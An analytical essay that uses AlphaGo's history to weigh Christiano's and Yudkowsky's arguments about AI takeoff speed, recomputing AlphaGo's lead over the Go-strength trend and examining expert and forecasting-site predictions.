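Without an agreed way to choose cases, each side can pick the examples that suit it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this "reference class tennis" and says that neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky entirely avoided it. Christiano could point to computers, ships and the world economy, and Yudkowsky to the Wright brothers' aeroplane and nuclear weapons.

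Yudkowsky agreed that the Wrights had built earlier machines, but said that these did not fly under power at all, rather than flying 80 percent slower. Christiano replied that the first aeroplane was not very useful and needed great improvement before it mattered, by which time aviation had become more like an industry. He thought this also explained why so few people had worked on flight at first.

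AI Impacts' data give each man some support. Its series of flight speed records contains only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956, but the series starts with the Wrights' own flights in 1903, so it can't show whether the first flight was a jump. Aeroplanes produced a much larger jump in another measure in 1919, when the first non-stop transatlantic flight put the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean 351 years ahead of trend. That jump need not have surprised anyone, because aeroplanes had been improving for sixteen years. Their range had grown over that time, but greater range didn't affect this measure until an aeroplane could cross the whole ocean.

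Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Christiano, who said they were further along the spectrum than almost anything else. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country responsible for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending, so this was not a tiny group surprising the world with a clever idea. But the bomb shows that a jump can happen in a field where governments spend heavily, which is the situation Christiano expected for general AI. The project cost only a couple of percent of total munitions spending, so a small project can matter more than the rest of a large industry.

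Yudkowsky also used nuclear physics to explain how a gradual change can have a sudden effect. In a nuclear reactor, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor k is the ratio between them. After n generations, the number of neutrons is

neutrons after n generations = starting number × k^n

After 10,000 generations, a reaction with k at 0.999 shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size, while one with k at 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold, even though the two reactors are almost identical in design. Yudkowsky thought AI that improves AI might behave the same way, so that a system just below the threshold would give little warning of what a slightly better one could do.

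Christiano thought such a threshold would be visible earlier. He suggested that one could estimate how long any AI system would take to improve itself explosively without human help, and guessed that this time might halve every year. A system that needed two years would then appear well before one that needed two hours, and whoever had the two-year system would use it. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year system would come first, but thought the two-hour system might arrive less than two years later, before the earlier system had finished.

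Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar exchange about human evolution, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples. Yudkowsky argued that a fairly small change to an ape's brain had made spaceships possible, while chimpanzees do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large and easy gains had remained unused, whereas AI companies will be looking for such gains. This extends his argument about neglected fields to evolution. Yudkowsky replied that the example still proves that a small change can have such a large effect, and that companies may find a sudden route to such gains before they find a gradual one.

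### The EfficientZero exchange

In November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that contradicted Christiano. Academic researchers had published EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from about two hours of play. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which learned from rewards, estimates of who was winning and the moves chosen by its search. EfficientZero also learned to predict its own internal description of the next screen, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step instead of a few.

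Yudkowsky compared EfficientZero's 100,000 frames of play with a figure of 200 million for MuZero. If the two programs had reached the same level, that would have been a 2,000-fold improvement by academics in an area where DeepMind had put in substantial effort. He wrote that this, if true, looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view".

The improvement turned out to be much smaller, because MuZero had reached a higher level with its extra practice. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the most efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much play to match EfficientZero. Christiano guessed that the best methods had become about four times more efficient in one recent year and twice as efficient in the next, so another fourfold gain was not remarkable. He also doubted that DeepMind had been trying to learn from so little play. Soon afterwards DeepMind published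 similar work, in which the same basic idea made MuZero about twice as efficient. Someone at DeepMind told Beth Barnes, another participant in the discussion, that the company had tried the idea before it was interested in learning from little data, and dropped it because it did not help.

Yudkowsky conceded that a fourfold improvement over two years was normal for software and told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point". He had expected something that was possible on his view but unlikely on Christiano's, and it mostly had not happened.

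The episode is only weak evidence about general AI, because few people had been working on Go and Christiano's view would have allowed a fairly large jump in Go anyway. He said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard and failed, and might then have given a similar-sized project only a 10 to 20 percent chance of big progress. Yudkowsky could still worry that the frontier leading to general AI might be another area where nobody had worked very hard for a couple of years.

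### Whether a neglected field can explain away any jump

One reader of the debate thought Christiano's argument depended too much on where one draws the boundaries of a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight before the Wrights, but quite a few were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If some future "Technology X" suddenly produced general AI, Christiano's defenders could say, as they could after any jump, that AI was a crowded field but Technology X was not.

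Someone who already knows AlphaGo's result can make its field look crowded or neglected by choosing how to define the field. In 2014, thousands of people were working on deep learning and dozens had written Go programs, but very few were using large neural networks to play Go, and no team the size of DeepMind's was doing so.

The fairest way to avoid this is to choose the measure first, then count the people and money aimed at improving it before the jump. For AlphaGo, the measure is the strength of the best Go program. Brundage noted that DeepMind's team was much larger than its rivals', and anyone could have seen before 2015 that individuals and small teams had built the leading programs. The small earlier effort is therefore more than an excuse invented afterwards, but it shows only that a jump was possible. Most neglected fields do not jump in any given year, and neglect alone was no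 particular reason to expect a jump in Go.

Christiano also described results that would count against his view. It would be seriously challenged if big AI applications came from clever insights in fields that were not crowded, and he wanted to put numbers on "big" and "crowded". He expected that whatever leads to transformative AI will have had more work behind it than language models had in 2021, so he would be wrong if a much more obscure method got there first. He also roughly predicted that revenue from OpenAI's programming assistant Codex would reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Sales of AI programming tools have since grown far faster than that, which counts against his numbers but not necessarily against smooth growth.

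The forecast about world output is precise but much less useful as a test. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep most AI out of the economy until very late, so years of ordinary growth would not prove either man wrong. By the time output doubled in a single year, it might be too late to act on the result.

Yudkowsky's view is no easier to test. He thought the future was mostly unpredictable and often could not name an event that he and Christiano would predict differently. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky still counted surprising results as successes. That is a mistake because ordinary results are evidence too. If Yudkowsky's view gives each new result in some field a 30 percent chance of being a jump and Christiano's gives it 10 percent, a jump favours Yudkowsky's view by 3 to 1. An ordinary result favours Christiano's by 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, so between four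 and five ordinary results cancel out one jump. Someone who remembers AlphaGo and forgets the ordinary results will overestimate how well Yudkowsky's view has done.

A fair comparison would list fields in advance, record how many people work on each, and count both the jumps and the years without one in every field. AI Impacts' survey cannot provide this comparison because the group chose cases where it already suspected a jump.

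However, the number of people working in a field may be a result of smooth progress rather than its cause. The critic who imagined Technology X suggested that fields may become crowded because they offer many small improvements, which ordinary researchers can find and companies can sell. Where progress depends on a few large ideas, fewer people can contribute. If so, the number of people working on AI would not rule out a large idea that nobody has had yet. Christiano replied that the same reasoning should apply to solar panels, rockets and semiconductors, and that sudden advances account for only a small share of the progress in such technologies.

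## How far above the trend AlphaGo stood

Christiano's guess that DeepMind ended up about ten years ahead of the trend came from a calculation he did during his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky. He needed the rate at which Go programs had improved before AlphaGo, and ratings that put AlphaGo and the earlier programs on one scale, but the data for both are poor. Depending on the rate and ratings one chooses, AlphaGo could have been anywhere from slightly behind the trend to more than twenty years ahead, though neither extreme is very plausible.

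### Records of earlier programs

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The report came out nearly two years before AlphaGo played Fan Hui, so the result can't have influenced the estimate.

Much of the early evidence is guesswork from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, and from Sensei's Library, a Go wiki. Fotland warned that the early data were poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000, is a better source. Its winner played strong teenagers of about 6 dan, who gave it a large handicap, and the prizes grew as the handicaps shrank. Programs gained a little under a stone a year in these games, but not steadily. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year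 and didn't change in three other years.

From 2005 on, most of the data come from the KGS server, where programs played rated games against people. Zen19, a version of Zen, improved by close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013. Sensei's Library also recorded when each program first held a grade for at least 20 rated games in a row, and those dates show about the same pace.

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses public games between leading programs and people. It converts each result into a statement about the program's grade. At the end of 1997, for example, three Taiwanese trainee professionals each gave the program Handtalk eleven stones. The site counts them as amateur 6 dans, and a 6 dan who gives eleven stones should be an even match for a 6 kyu. Handtalk won two of the three games, so it was probably around 6 kyu or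 slightly better.

These records show the average rate of progress over decades much better than the level in any one year. Public games were rare, and each one shows only that a program was probably above or below some grade. The result also depends on what a handicap is worth. The human players' grades came from several national and online systems, and computer-go.info treated nearly all of them as equivalent. Hardware ranged from two-core laptops at an event in November 2014 to AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. On KGS, programmers could use any machine, and they tended to use better ones for important competitions.

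Progress also slowed before AlphaGo. Zen held 5 dan in 2011, but the versions of Zen and Crazy Stone that DeepMind tested in 2015 had reached only 6 dan. At the earlier rate, programs would have gained four grades in those four years instead of one. Brundage noticed the slowdown too, as well as a new burst of progress in the weeks before DeepMind announced its result.

Go programs had stalled before. According to computer-go.info, they could make little use of faster processors between about 2000 and 2006, but tree search then allowed them to benefit from the extra speed. The slow years before 2015 may have been another pause in a longer trend, and four years of rough grades are too little evidence of a new, slower trend.

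### Christiano's calculation

Christiano first measured the gain in stones. He put the best programs at 4 to 5 dan in 2012 and AlphaGo Fan four or five stones higher about four years later. He attributed one of those stones to extra hardware during games. At one stone a year, that gain is hardly a jump.

But he thought this understated what DeepMind had done, because AlphaGo Fan was an early version and was still improving very fast. It seemed fairer to him to wait and measure the final version. He credited that version with about eight more stones, subtracted about three for hardware and some for inflated ratings, and estimated that DeepMind was five years ahead of its nearest competitors.

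Later the same day he repeated the calculation in Elo points:

progress = 3,200 points ÷ 200 points per year = 16 years

lead = 16 years − 5 years elapsed (2012 to 2017) = 11 years

Christiano called the final program AlphaZero, but the ratings he used are for AlphaGo Zero. He linked the paper in which Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero and rated it at 5,185. That is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929, which matches Christiano's figure of about 3,200.

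The rate of 200 points a year was Christiano's own estimate. If progress were instead one amateur grade a year, which DeepMind equated to 230 points, the lead would shrink to nine years.

He then attributed at least two of the eleven years to better hardware during games, which left nine. After also allowing for self-play bias in the ratings, he thought seven to nine years sounded right. In a later addition, he gave ten years as his best overall guess and agreed that this was a lot more than five. He did not itemise the increase to ten, but said he had understated how much of the gap lay between the old programs and Lee Sedol.

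He treated the Crazy Stone in DeepMind's tournament as a 2012 program, but it was the 2015 version. If we keep its rating and correct the date, AlphaGo Zero made 16 years of progress in 2 years, a lead of 14 years. If we keep 2012 as the starting point, we need a lower rating. Christiano's 4 to 5 dan is one or two grades below the 2015 version's 6 dan. At 230 points a grade, this increases the gap to between 3,500 and 3,700 points and the lead to between 12 and 14 years. Both corrections make the jump larger. The error would be harmless only if programs had made no progress from 2012 to 2015.

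The hardware correction is also open to question, because Christiano applied it to AlphaGo Zero but not to the trend. Grace thought faster hardware accounted for about half of earlier progress in Go. This estimate drew on tests in which each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels.

If Christiano's two years cover only the hardware beyond what normal growth would have supplied, he was right not to adjust the trend. If they cover the whole hardware difference between AlphaGo Zero and Crazy Stone, the remaining 2,856 points are software progress, and we should compare them with a software trend of about 100 points a year. That gives a lead of 24 years, which is almost certainly too high because it counts everything AlphaGo Zero gained from its huge training runs as better software.

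### AlphaGo Fan and the choice of baseline

The same method gives a much smaller lead for the version that beat Fan Hui. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* rates AlphaGo Fan running on many machines at 3,140, which is 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, or about six years of progress at 200 points a year. DeepMind was three years ahead if Crazy Stone's rating represents 2012, and six years ahead if it represents 2015. On a single machine, AlphaGo Fan was rated 2,890, or 961 points above Crazy Stone, which reduces the lead to two years or five years under the same assumptions.

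The table repeats the calculation for the later versions. Every row assumes 200 points a year and counts elapsed time in calendar years.

| Version | Points above Crazy Stone | Years of progress | Lead, counting from 2012 | Lead, counting from 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, one GPU | 252 | 1.3 | 2 years behind | 1 year |
| AlphaGo Fan, one machine with 8 GPUs | 961 | 4.8 | 2 years | 5 years |
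| AlphaGo Fan, many machines | 1,211 | 6.1 | 3 years | 6 years |
| AlphaGo Lee | 1,810 | 9.1 | 5 years | 8 years |
| AlphaGo Master | 2,929 | 14.6 | 10 years | 13 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 3,256 | 16.3 | 11 years | 14 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, less two years for hardware | 2,856 | 14.3 | 9 years | 12 years |

The one-GPU row is too pessimistic because that machine was badly balanced. In the other rows, the choice of version matters more than the choice of baseline year. The lead is a few years for the program that beat Fan Hui, as Brundage also suggested in 2016, and a decade or more for the whole project.

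The ratings of Master and Zero are also less reliable, because they include no games against people. The best-supported figure for a version that had beaten a top professional is therefore five to eight years, for AlphaGo Lee.

These numbers depend on the assumed rate of progress. If the slow period from 2011 to 2015 was the real trend, programs were gaining only about 58 points a year, and AlphaGo Fan's 1,211-point jump represents 21 years of progress. Grace found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades, so a jump of the same size in chess would have equaled 24 years of progress. AlphaGo's lead in years looks modest partly because Go programs had been improving quickly before it.

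### The dispute over stones and Elo

Yudkowsky distrusted Christiano's first calculation because it measured strength in stones. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps, and whether professional grades were close together in Elo as well as in stones. He considered Elo the obvious measure and worried that someone who already knew the result had looked for a scale on which AlphaGo seemed predictable.

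Based on his own sense of Go, he thought that going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years was an enormous leap. He also doubted that the earlier programs had really been 5 dan, except perhaps under narrow conditions such as particular time limits.

Christiano replied that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the gap between neighbouring amateur grades. He had taken the conversion from DeepMind, though he didn't entirely believe it. He also pointed out that the graph of earlier progress was older than AlphaGo, so nobody could have designed it with hindsight. Christiano redid the sum in Elo only after Yudkowsky had accepted his explanation of the units, and his estimate roughly doubled. His first calculation had therefore made the jump look smaller, although he hadn't picked stones to make AlphaGo look predictable.

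The 5 dan figure is hard to doubt, because Grace's sources included programs that had held their grades over at least 20 consecutive rated games against people.

DeepMind's tournament provides a check on the conversion. In some games, Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi each received four handicap stones. White kept the usual compensation for moving second, so the four stones were worth only three free moves. The handicap raised the programs' ratings by 597, 525 and 458 points, so a free move was worth about 200 points to Crazy Stone, 175 to Zen and 150 to Pachi, the weakest of the three.

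DeepMind's list of KGS grades gives a similar answer. GNU Go, an older open-source program, was 5 kyu and rated 431. Crazy Stone was ten grades and 1,498 points higher, or about 150 points a grade. All these points-per-grade figures are below 230. If programs had been gaining one grade a year, Christiano's 200 points a year is at the high end, and a lower rate would put AlphaGo more years ahead of the trend. At 150 points a year, counting from 2012, AlphaGo Fan was five years ahead and AlphaGo Zero seventeen.

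Measuring AlphaGo's own gains in handicap stones has the opposite effect. AlphaGo Fan, running on one machine, won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone when Crazy Stone had three free moves, so it was about four stones stronger. Running on many machines added roughly one more stone. DeepMind reported a gain of three stones for each of the next two versions, which puts Master about eleven stones above Crazy Stone. At one stone a year, that is a lead of six years counting from 2012 or nine counting from 2015, compared with ten or thirteen using Elo ratings.

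The difference arises because a handicap stone is worth more Elo points at higher levels of play, and perhaps also because of self-play bias. Elo predicts who wins, so it is the better scale for judging whether a rival could still compete. Handicap stones are easier to compare with the historical trend, which Grace measured in grades.

Professional grades cause a further problem, as Yudkowsky suspected. The four-stone win over a 9 dan in 2012 put the best program at about amateur 5½ dan on computer-go.info's scale, which treats a professional 9 dan as equal to an amateur 9 dan. On that scale, a program improving by one stone a year would have caught up with Lee Sedol in 2015 or 2016. AlphaGo would then have been on schedule, and close to the date that the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated in 2011.

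But the conversion is probably wrong. It makes Fan Hui, a professional 2 dan, equal to an amateur 6⅔ dan, less than one stone above Crazy Stone's 6 dan on KGS. DeepMind used a rating of 2,908 for Fan, which is 979 points above Crazy Stone. The handicap games support the larger gap, since AlphaGo on one machine had nearly the same rating as Fan and was about four stones stronger than Crazy Stone. The conversion seems to put professionals about three stones too close to the programs. The four-stone win in 2012 was also only one game against one 9 dan, so it doesn't show that programs were within four stones of Lee. AlphaGo's win against Lee was ahead of the trend, even though the public record of handicap games makes it look on trend.

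### The ten-year threshold

AI Impacts has not published a completed case study of Go. Its investigation of discontinuities covered 21 areas, including chess and image recognition but not Go. An index of case studies on its wiki lists a page for chess but none for Go, although it also lists a page of incomplete cases.

The group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates when programs reached the level of beginners and of the best players, but does not calculate how far AlphaGo departed from the trend. *Trends in algorithmic progress* (AI Impacts, 2017) repeats the finding that programs improved by one stone a year, with a warning that nobody had updated it for developments since 2013.

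In every row of the table, AlphaGo Fan falls short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. AlphaGo Zero meets that threshold before any corrections, but Christiano's range of seven to nine years is just below it, and his final guess is ten years. No plausible version of the calculation comes near the hundred years required for a large jump. Still, AlphaGo's lead over the trend was probably larger than any jump in AI Impacts' series of chess ratings, the biggest of which was four years.

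The data on Go are also too noisy for a jump of a few years to stand out. When the Ing Cup record improved by four stones in one year, programs got three years ahead of the trend of one stone per year. AlphaGo Fan's lead, counted from 2012, was no larger. Part of the Ing Cup jump may be an artefact, though, because the tournament recorded progress in steps of at least two stones.

AI Impacts' definition also requires the progress to happen on a single occasion, and DeepMind's came in several steps, each well short of ten years. AlphaGo Fan was three or six years ahead of trend. If we compare each later version with the one before it, still at 200 points a year, AlphaGo Lee was a jump of 2.6 years, Master 4.8 and AlphaGo Zero 0.8.

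If we use only the best rating at the end of each year, as AI Impacts did for chess, AlphaGo Lee and Master fall into one step, because Master appeared on 29 December 2016. That step still equals only 7.6 years of progress at the earlier rate. AlphaGo Zero passes the threshold only if we compare it directly with Crazy Stone and treat two years of work at DeepMind as one event.

The case for separate jumps gets weaker if we let the trend change. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee could count as the two surprising results that AI Impacts requires for a new, faster trend. DeepMind gained 595 points in the five months from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, a rate of about 1,400 a year. At that rate, Master should have been about 1,100 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee when it appeared nine and a half months later, and its rating was 1,119 points higher. DeepMind's progress after 2015 was therefore fairly steady,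 but about seven times as fast as the trend Christiano used for earlier programs.

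## Who expected the result, and when

DeepMind's *Nature* paper said people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, and that became the usual account. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, also said in 2016 that experts had expected to wait ten years, according to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. But Brundage knew of no systematic survey of expert opinion on computer Go, and several people had expected programs to reach the top much sooner.

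### Forecasts from 2011 to 2015

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and projected that they would overtake the best humans in four years, which was about a year too early. Some of that accuracy was luck. Progress slowed after 2011, and Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have named a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015.

Bostrom also extrapolated from past progress, writing in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. DeepMind's ratings later put Crazy Stone about 1,600 points below Lee Sedol's level, or eight years of progress at 200 points a year, so Bostrom had read the trend about right. Yamashita's forecast was closer to the actual date but too optimistic about the trend.

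In 2014, a reporter for *Wired* asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom answered "maybe ten years", without extrapolating from anything, and added that he did not like to make predictions. The reporter approved of his caution because Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had given a similar estimate in 2007. Hsu's ten-year forecast turned out to be very good, since AlphaGo won in 2016.

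Some leading specialists gave no date. In *Go-bot, Go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote that progress had slowed over the past few years but that programs would "eventually" play as well as human grandmasters. Their own program, Fuego, had beaten a top professional in 2009 on the small 9-by-9 board. They expected programs to reach grandmaster level by adding a little Go knowledge to random playouts, and thought it best not to evaluate positions at all. They did not discuss neural networks. AlphaGo later used one, its value network, to evaluate positions.

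Five months later, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey gave people a reason to expect faster progress. They trained a neural network on professional games, and it won 86 percent of its games against GNU Go without any search. Yamashita told other Go programmers about their paper within days. The Chessprogramming wiki lists an *MIT Technology Review* headline from that December, in which neural networks "Look Set to Thrash the Best Human Go Players". GNU Go was a weak program, so that prediction depended on the networks improving quickly.

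In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most. Around the same time, according to Alex Champandard, a gathering of game-AI specialists generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress in Go. Before DeepMind's announcement, Brundage and others also said on Twitter that Coulom was too pessimistic.

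These early forecasts are evidence that the result was not unthinkable, but Brundage collected them after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, and people are more likely to bring up a forecast that came true. The specialists' view is the most informative because they identified what would make the difference.

### Metaculus and the Fan Hui announcement

Forecasting websites provide better records because they store each probability with its date. Adrian (2015) asked on Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities, whether an AI player would beat a professionally ranked human at Go in 2016. The question opened on 22 December 2015 and closed on 1 March 2016. AlphaGo had beaten Fan more than two months before the question opened, but DeepMind kept the match secret until 27 January.

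The final forecast, from 131 people, was 90 percent. Accounts differ on what it was before the announcement. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a blog post about prediction markets, puts it at 30 percent, while people discussing AlphaGo later that year put it at about 20 percent.

The site's scores make it possible to check. For a question that resolves Yes, Metaculus scores a forecast of probability p as

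score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

and averages this over the time the question was open. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0, 90 percent scores 85, 30 percent scores −74 and 20 percent scores −132. The question was open for 36 days before the announcement and 34 days after it. If the forecast had been 30 percent and then 90 percent, the average would be about +3. Starting from 20 percent, it would be about −27. Metaculus lists the community's score as −4.4, which corresponds to an early forecast of about 27 percent. The forecast must have moved around within each period, so this is approximate, but 30 percent is closer than 20.

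The forecast stayed below 100 percent because users debated whether the match against Fan was official enough to count. That match had also taken place in 2015, and the question asked about 2016. Metaculus resolved the question on 15 March, the day the Seoul match ended.

### Forecasts for the match against Lee Sedol

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site connected with the research that produced the term "superforecaster", for people with exceptionally good forecasting records. Its question, *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016), opened on 2 February, after the Fan Hui news, so it has no earlier figure to compare. On 8 March, the day before the match, the forecast was 65 percent for AlphaGo. Metaculus had 64 percent, and both had been fairly stable for weeks. (Good Judgment Open now displays a final forecast of 98 percent, but the question closed on 12 March,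 when AlphaGo was already two games up.)

A player with a 58 percent chance of winning each game has a 65 percent chance of winning a best-of-five match. The forecasters therefore either thought the two sides were nearly equal or, more likely, did not know how much AlphaGo had improved since October.

People who knew Go were more confident in Lee. In a forum poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), only 23 of 113 votes went to AlphaGo, and some of those were probably cast after the match. When it ended, the forum member Uberdude (2016) congratulated the seven people who had predicted 4–1 to AlphaGo, but the poll now shows twelve votes for that score. Uberdude had expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1, but was very uncertain about AlphaGo's progress. Dunham's *Man vs machine* (2016) reported that Lee himself was confident he would win "at least this time". Experts interviewed for Scientific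 American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* thought he might still win.

Go players probably made worse predictions because they had studied the October games closely, and DeepMind had changed the program since then. They couldn't infer those changes from their knowledge of Go.

Opinion changed quickly once the match began. With three games left, Metaculus users gave Lee a 25 percent chance of winning at least one of them, and he won the fourth game of the match. On a question that opened in January 2017, after Master's online games, they ended up giving humans a 1 percent chance of beating AlphaGo that year.

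### The dispute over the superforecasters

In 2021 Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee. He had not disagreed at the time, and had bet his own money on their side. He cited this as a reason not to rely too much on superforecasters' judgment about AI.

A critic objected that the figures on the two sites were 65 and 64 percent. If so, the forecasters had been right, Yudkowsky had been wrong, and people should trust the forecasters a little more. The critic also thought that much of Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo depended on the victory having been a surprise.

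Yudkowsky replied that anyone could forecast on those sites, and that he had meant superforecasters in particular. He linked to a discussion on Good Judgment Open in which a superforecaster had given AlphaGo 10 percent and then lowered it to 5. This person's reasons were detailed:

- Lee was in a different league from Fan, who would be lucky to win one even game in ten against him, yet Fan had taken two informal games off AlphaGo.
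- A professional commentator, Myungwan Kim, had found weaknesses typical of Go programs in AlphaGo's play, and expected it to stop improving unless it played more games against 9 dan professionals.
- Chess programs had needed nine years to get from their first win over an International Master to beating Kasparov, and DeepMind had five months.

Another user asked why DeepMind would choose a date in March and offer a million dollars if its chances were that poor. The superforecaster did not want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. That was a mistake, because DeepMind knew how strong the current program was, and its willingness to play was the best public evidence of that strength.

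A second superforecaster on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo an 8 percent chance of winning, knowing that most users disagreed. This person had spent perhaps an hour on the question and said that part of the 8 percent was "playing the game". A forecaster who wants to climb the rankings has a reason to exaggerate their disagreement with the crowd, so the figure may understate what this person thought of AlphaGo's chances.

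Yudkowsky's memory therefore had some basis, but only from two people, and nobody in the 2021 discussion produced a group average. The critic accepted that Yudkowsky may have meant a subset of forecasters. He added that a fair number of Metaculus users had also chosen 20 percent, though more than 80 percent of all users there had gone higher. Someone else suggested that Yudkowsky was remembering the Metaculus figure from before the Fan Hui news. If so, he had the date wrong, but forecasters had still changed their minds sharply, which was what his argument depended on.

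### Surprise as evidence of a jump

The sharp change in the Metaculus forecast shows that the news surprised people, but it is weak evidence that AlphaGo was far above the trend. In December 2015 the forecasters were estimating the chance of something DeepMind had already done. They could have read about Facebook's program in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015), released a month earlier, but they did not know that DeepMind had a large team working on the problem. Had they known, they might have given a much higher probability without changing their view of how AI progresses.

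One forum member had heard, through Hassabis's Go teacher, that AlphaGo was only about British 3 dan in February 2015, but called this weak evidence. If it is right, the program gained several grades in eight months, and anyone inside DeepMind could have predicted the win.

A low probability for a single year is also compatible with expecting the event soon. Suppose someone thinks that, in every year until it happens, there is a 30 percent chance that a program will beat a professional. The chance that it happens within n years is then

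chance within n years = 1 − 0.7^n

This comes to 51 percent by the end of 2017 and 83 percent by the end of 2020. A forecaster with this view would give 30 percent for 2016 and still think Coulom far too pessimistic. At 200 points a year, programs would have needed about five years from 2015 to reach Fan's level, so the Metaculus users, if anything, expected faster progress than the trend implied.

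Bowling may have said five years because he expected steady improvement or because he expected a new method to produce a jump, so his forecast doesn't show that progress was smooth, either.

In the 2021 debate, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky gave too much weight to DeepMind finding an expert with a very bad forecast. Yudkowsky answered that people can always explain afterwards why an event was normal. He did not remember AI researchers announcing a year before AlphaGo that they were about to beat strong professionals and then the world champion. Yudkowsky said he would believe AI was more regular than it had seemed to him if Christiano had predicted anything like that in advance. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims the trend made AlphaGo predictable. Yamashita's extrapolation is a partial answer, but Bostrom used the same kind of trend and was off by eight years.

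### Surprise and the time to react

Being surprised is a problem for a government or a rival company whether or not progress was smooth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a fast takeoff as one in which transformative AI arrives while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away. A gradual takeoff could cause the same surprise if developers keep their results secret.

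AlphaGo's case suggests how much secrecy can shorten the public's warning of an AI advance. The match against Lee began 152 days after the match against Fan ended, but the public knew about AlphaGo for only the last 42 of those days. DeepMind had been improving the program for more than three months before the public learned of it. Most Go experts still expected Lee to win when the match began, so someone who had waited for them to agree that he was in danger would have had no warning.

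Brundage proposed regular forecasts of what would happen at different levels of effort, data and hardware. The game-AI specialists' opinion about Google could then have been stated as a probability, such as the chance of beating a top professional within two years if a large company put twenty people on the problem. Anyone who had to react could have watched for such a team as well as for the result. Some public signs of one appeared in 2015, including the network published by four people who later worked on AlphaGo, but nothing public showed how large DeepMind's project had become.

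## How quickly programs passed through the human range

Yudkowsky wrote in March 2016 that programs had been about as good as the best Go players for "a week in late January". AI Impacts found in 2020 that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. Both claims can be true, because Yudkowsky was describing only the very top of the human range, while AI Impacts was describing all of it.

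### From beginner to champion

Grace, who did the AI Impacts study, starts the 30 years in 1987, when programs already played better than human beginners. The first Go program dates from 1968, so programs took up to 19 years to reach that level. The 1987 date is as rough as the rest of the early record.

Grace chose 2017 as the end date, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. AlphaGo's three wins don't prove that it was the better player, so she also considered the version that DeepMind published that October, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke in May. If the May version could win more than 11 percent of its games against Ke, the October version should win more than half. The May version probably met this condition, because a program with only an 11 percent chance per game would win three in a row about once in 750 attempts.

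The earlier trend also implies that crossing the human range would take roughly thirty years. There are 36 grades from 30 kyu to amateur 7 dan, and the best professionals are perhaps three stones above that. At one stone a year, a program would need about 39 years to cross the whole range, or somewhat less if it started above 30 kyu.

| Date | Event | Level of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | First Go program | Unknown |
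| By 1987 | Programs pass human beginners | Above beginner |
| 1997 | Handtalk wins with an eleven-stone handicap | About 6 kyu |
| 2011 | Zen holds 5 dan on KGS | Strong amateur |
| 2015 | Crazy Stone and Zen hold 6 dan | Strong amateur |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | Professional |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Equal to the best players or better |
| January 2017 | Master completes 60 online wins | Clearly better in fast games |
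| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | Clearly better in slow games |

Programs took about five years to get from strong amateur to the level of the best professionals. They improved very unevenly, gaining about one grade in the first four years and the remaining 1,600 or so Elo points by the following March.

Fifteen months seems the best estimate of the time from AlphaGo's win over Fan to clear superiority over the best human players, though this depends on what counts as clear. AlphaGo beat Lee after five months, but a 4–1 score is weak evidence of a large gap. Master's online winning streak came after 15 months, and the match against Ke came after 19.

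DeepMind's ratings allow a rough check on Yudkowsky's week. AlphaGo gained about 27 rating points a week between the matches against Fan and Lee. If it improved steadily, it reached Lee's level of about 3,500 in the first half of January 2016, close to Yudkowsky's date. But in one week at that pace, its expected score against Lee would have risen only from about 48 to 52 percent. Going from winning 36 percent of games to winning 64 percent, still a fairly even contest, would have taken more than seven weeks.

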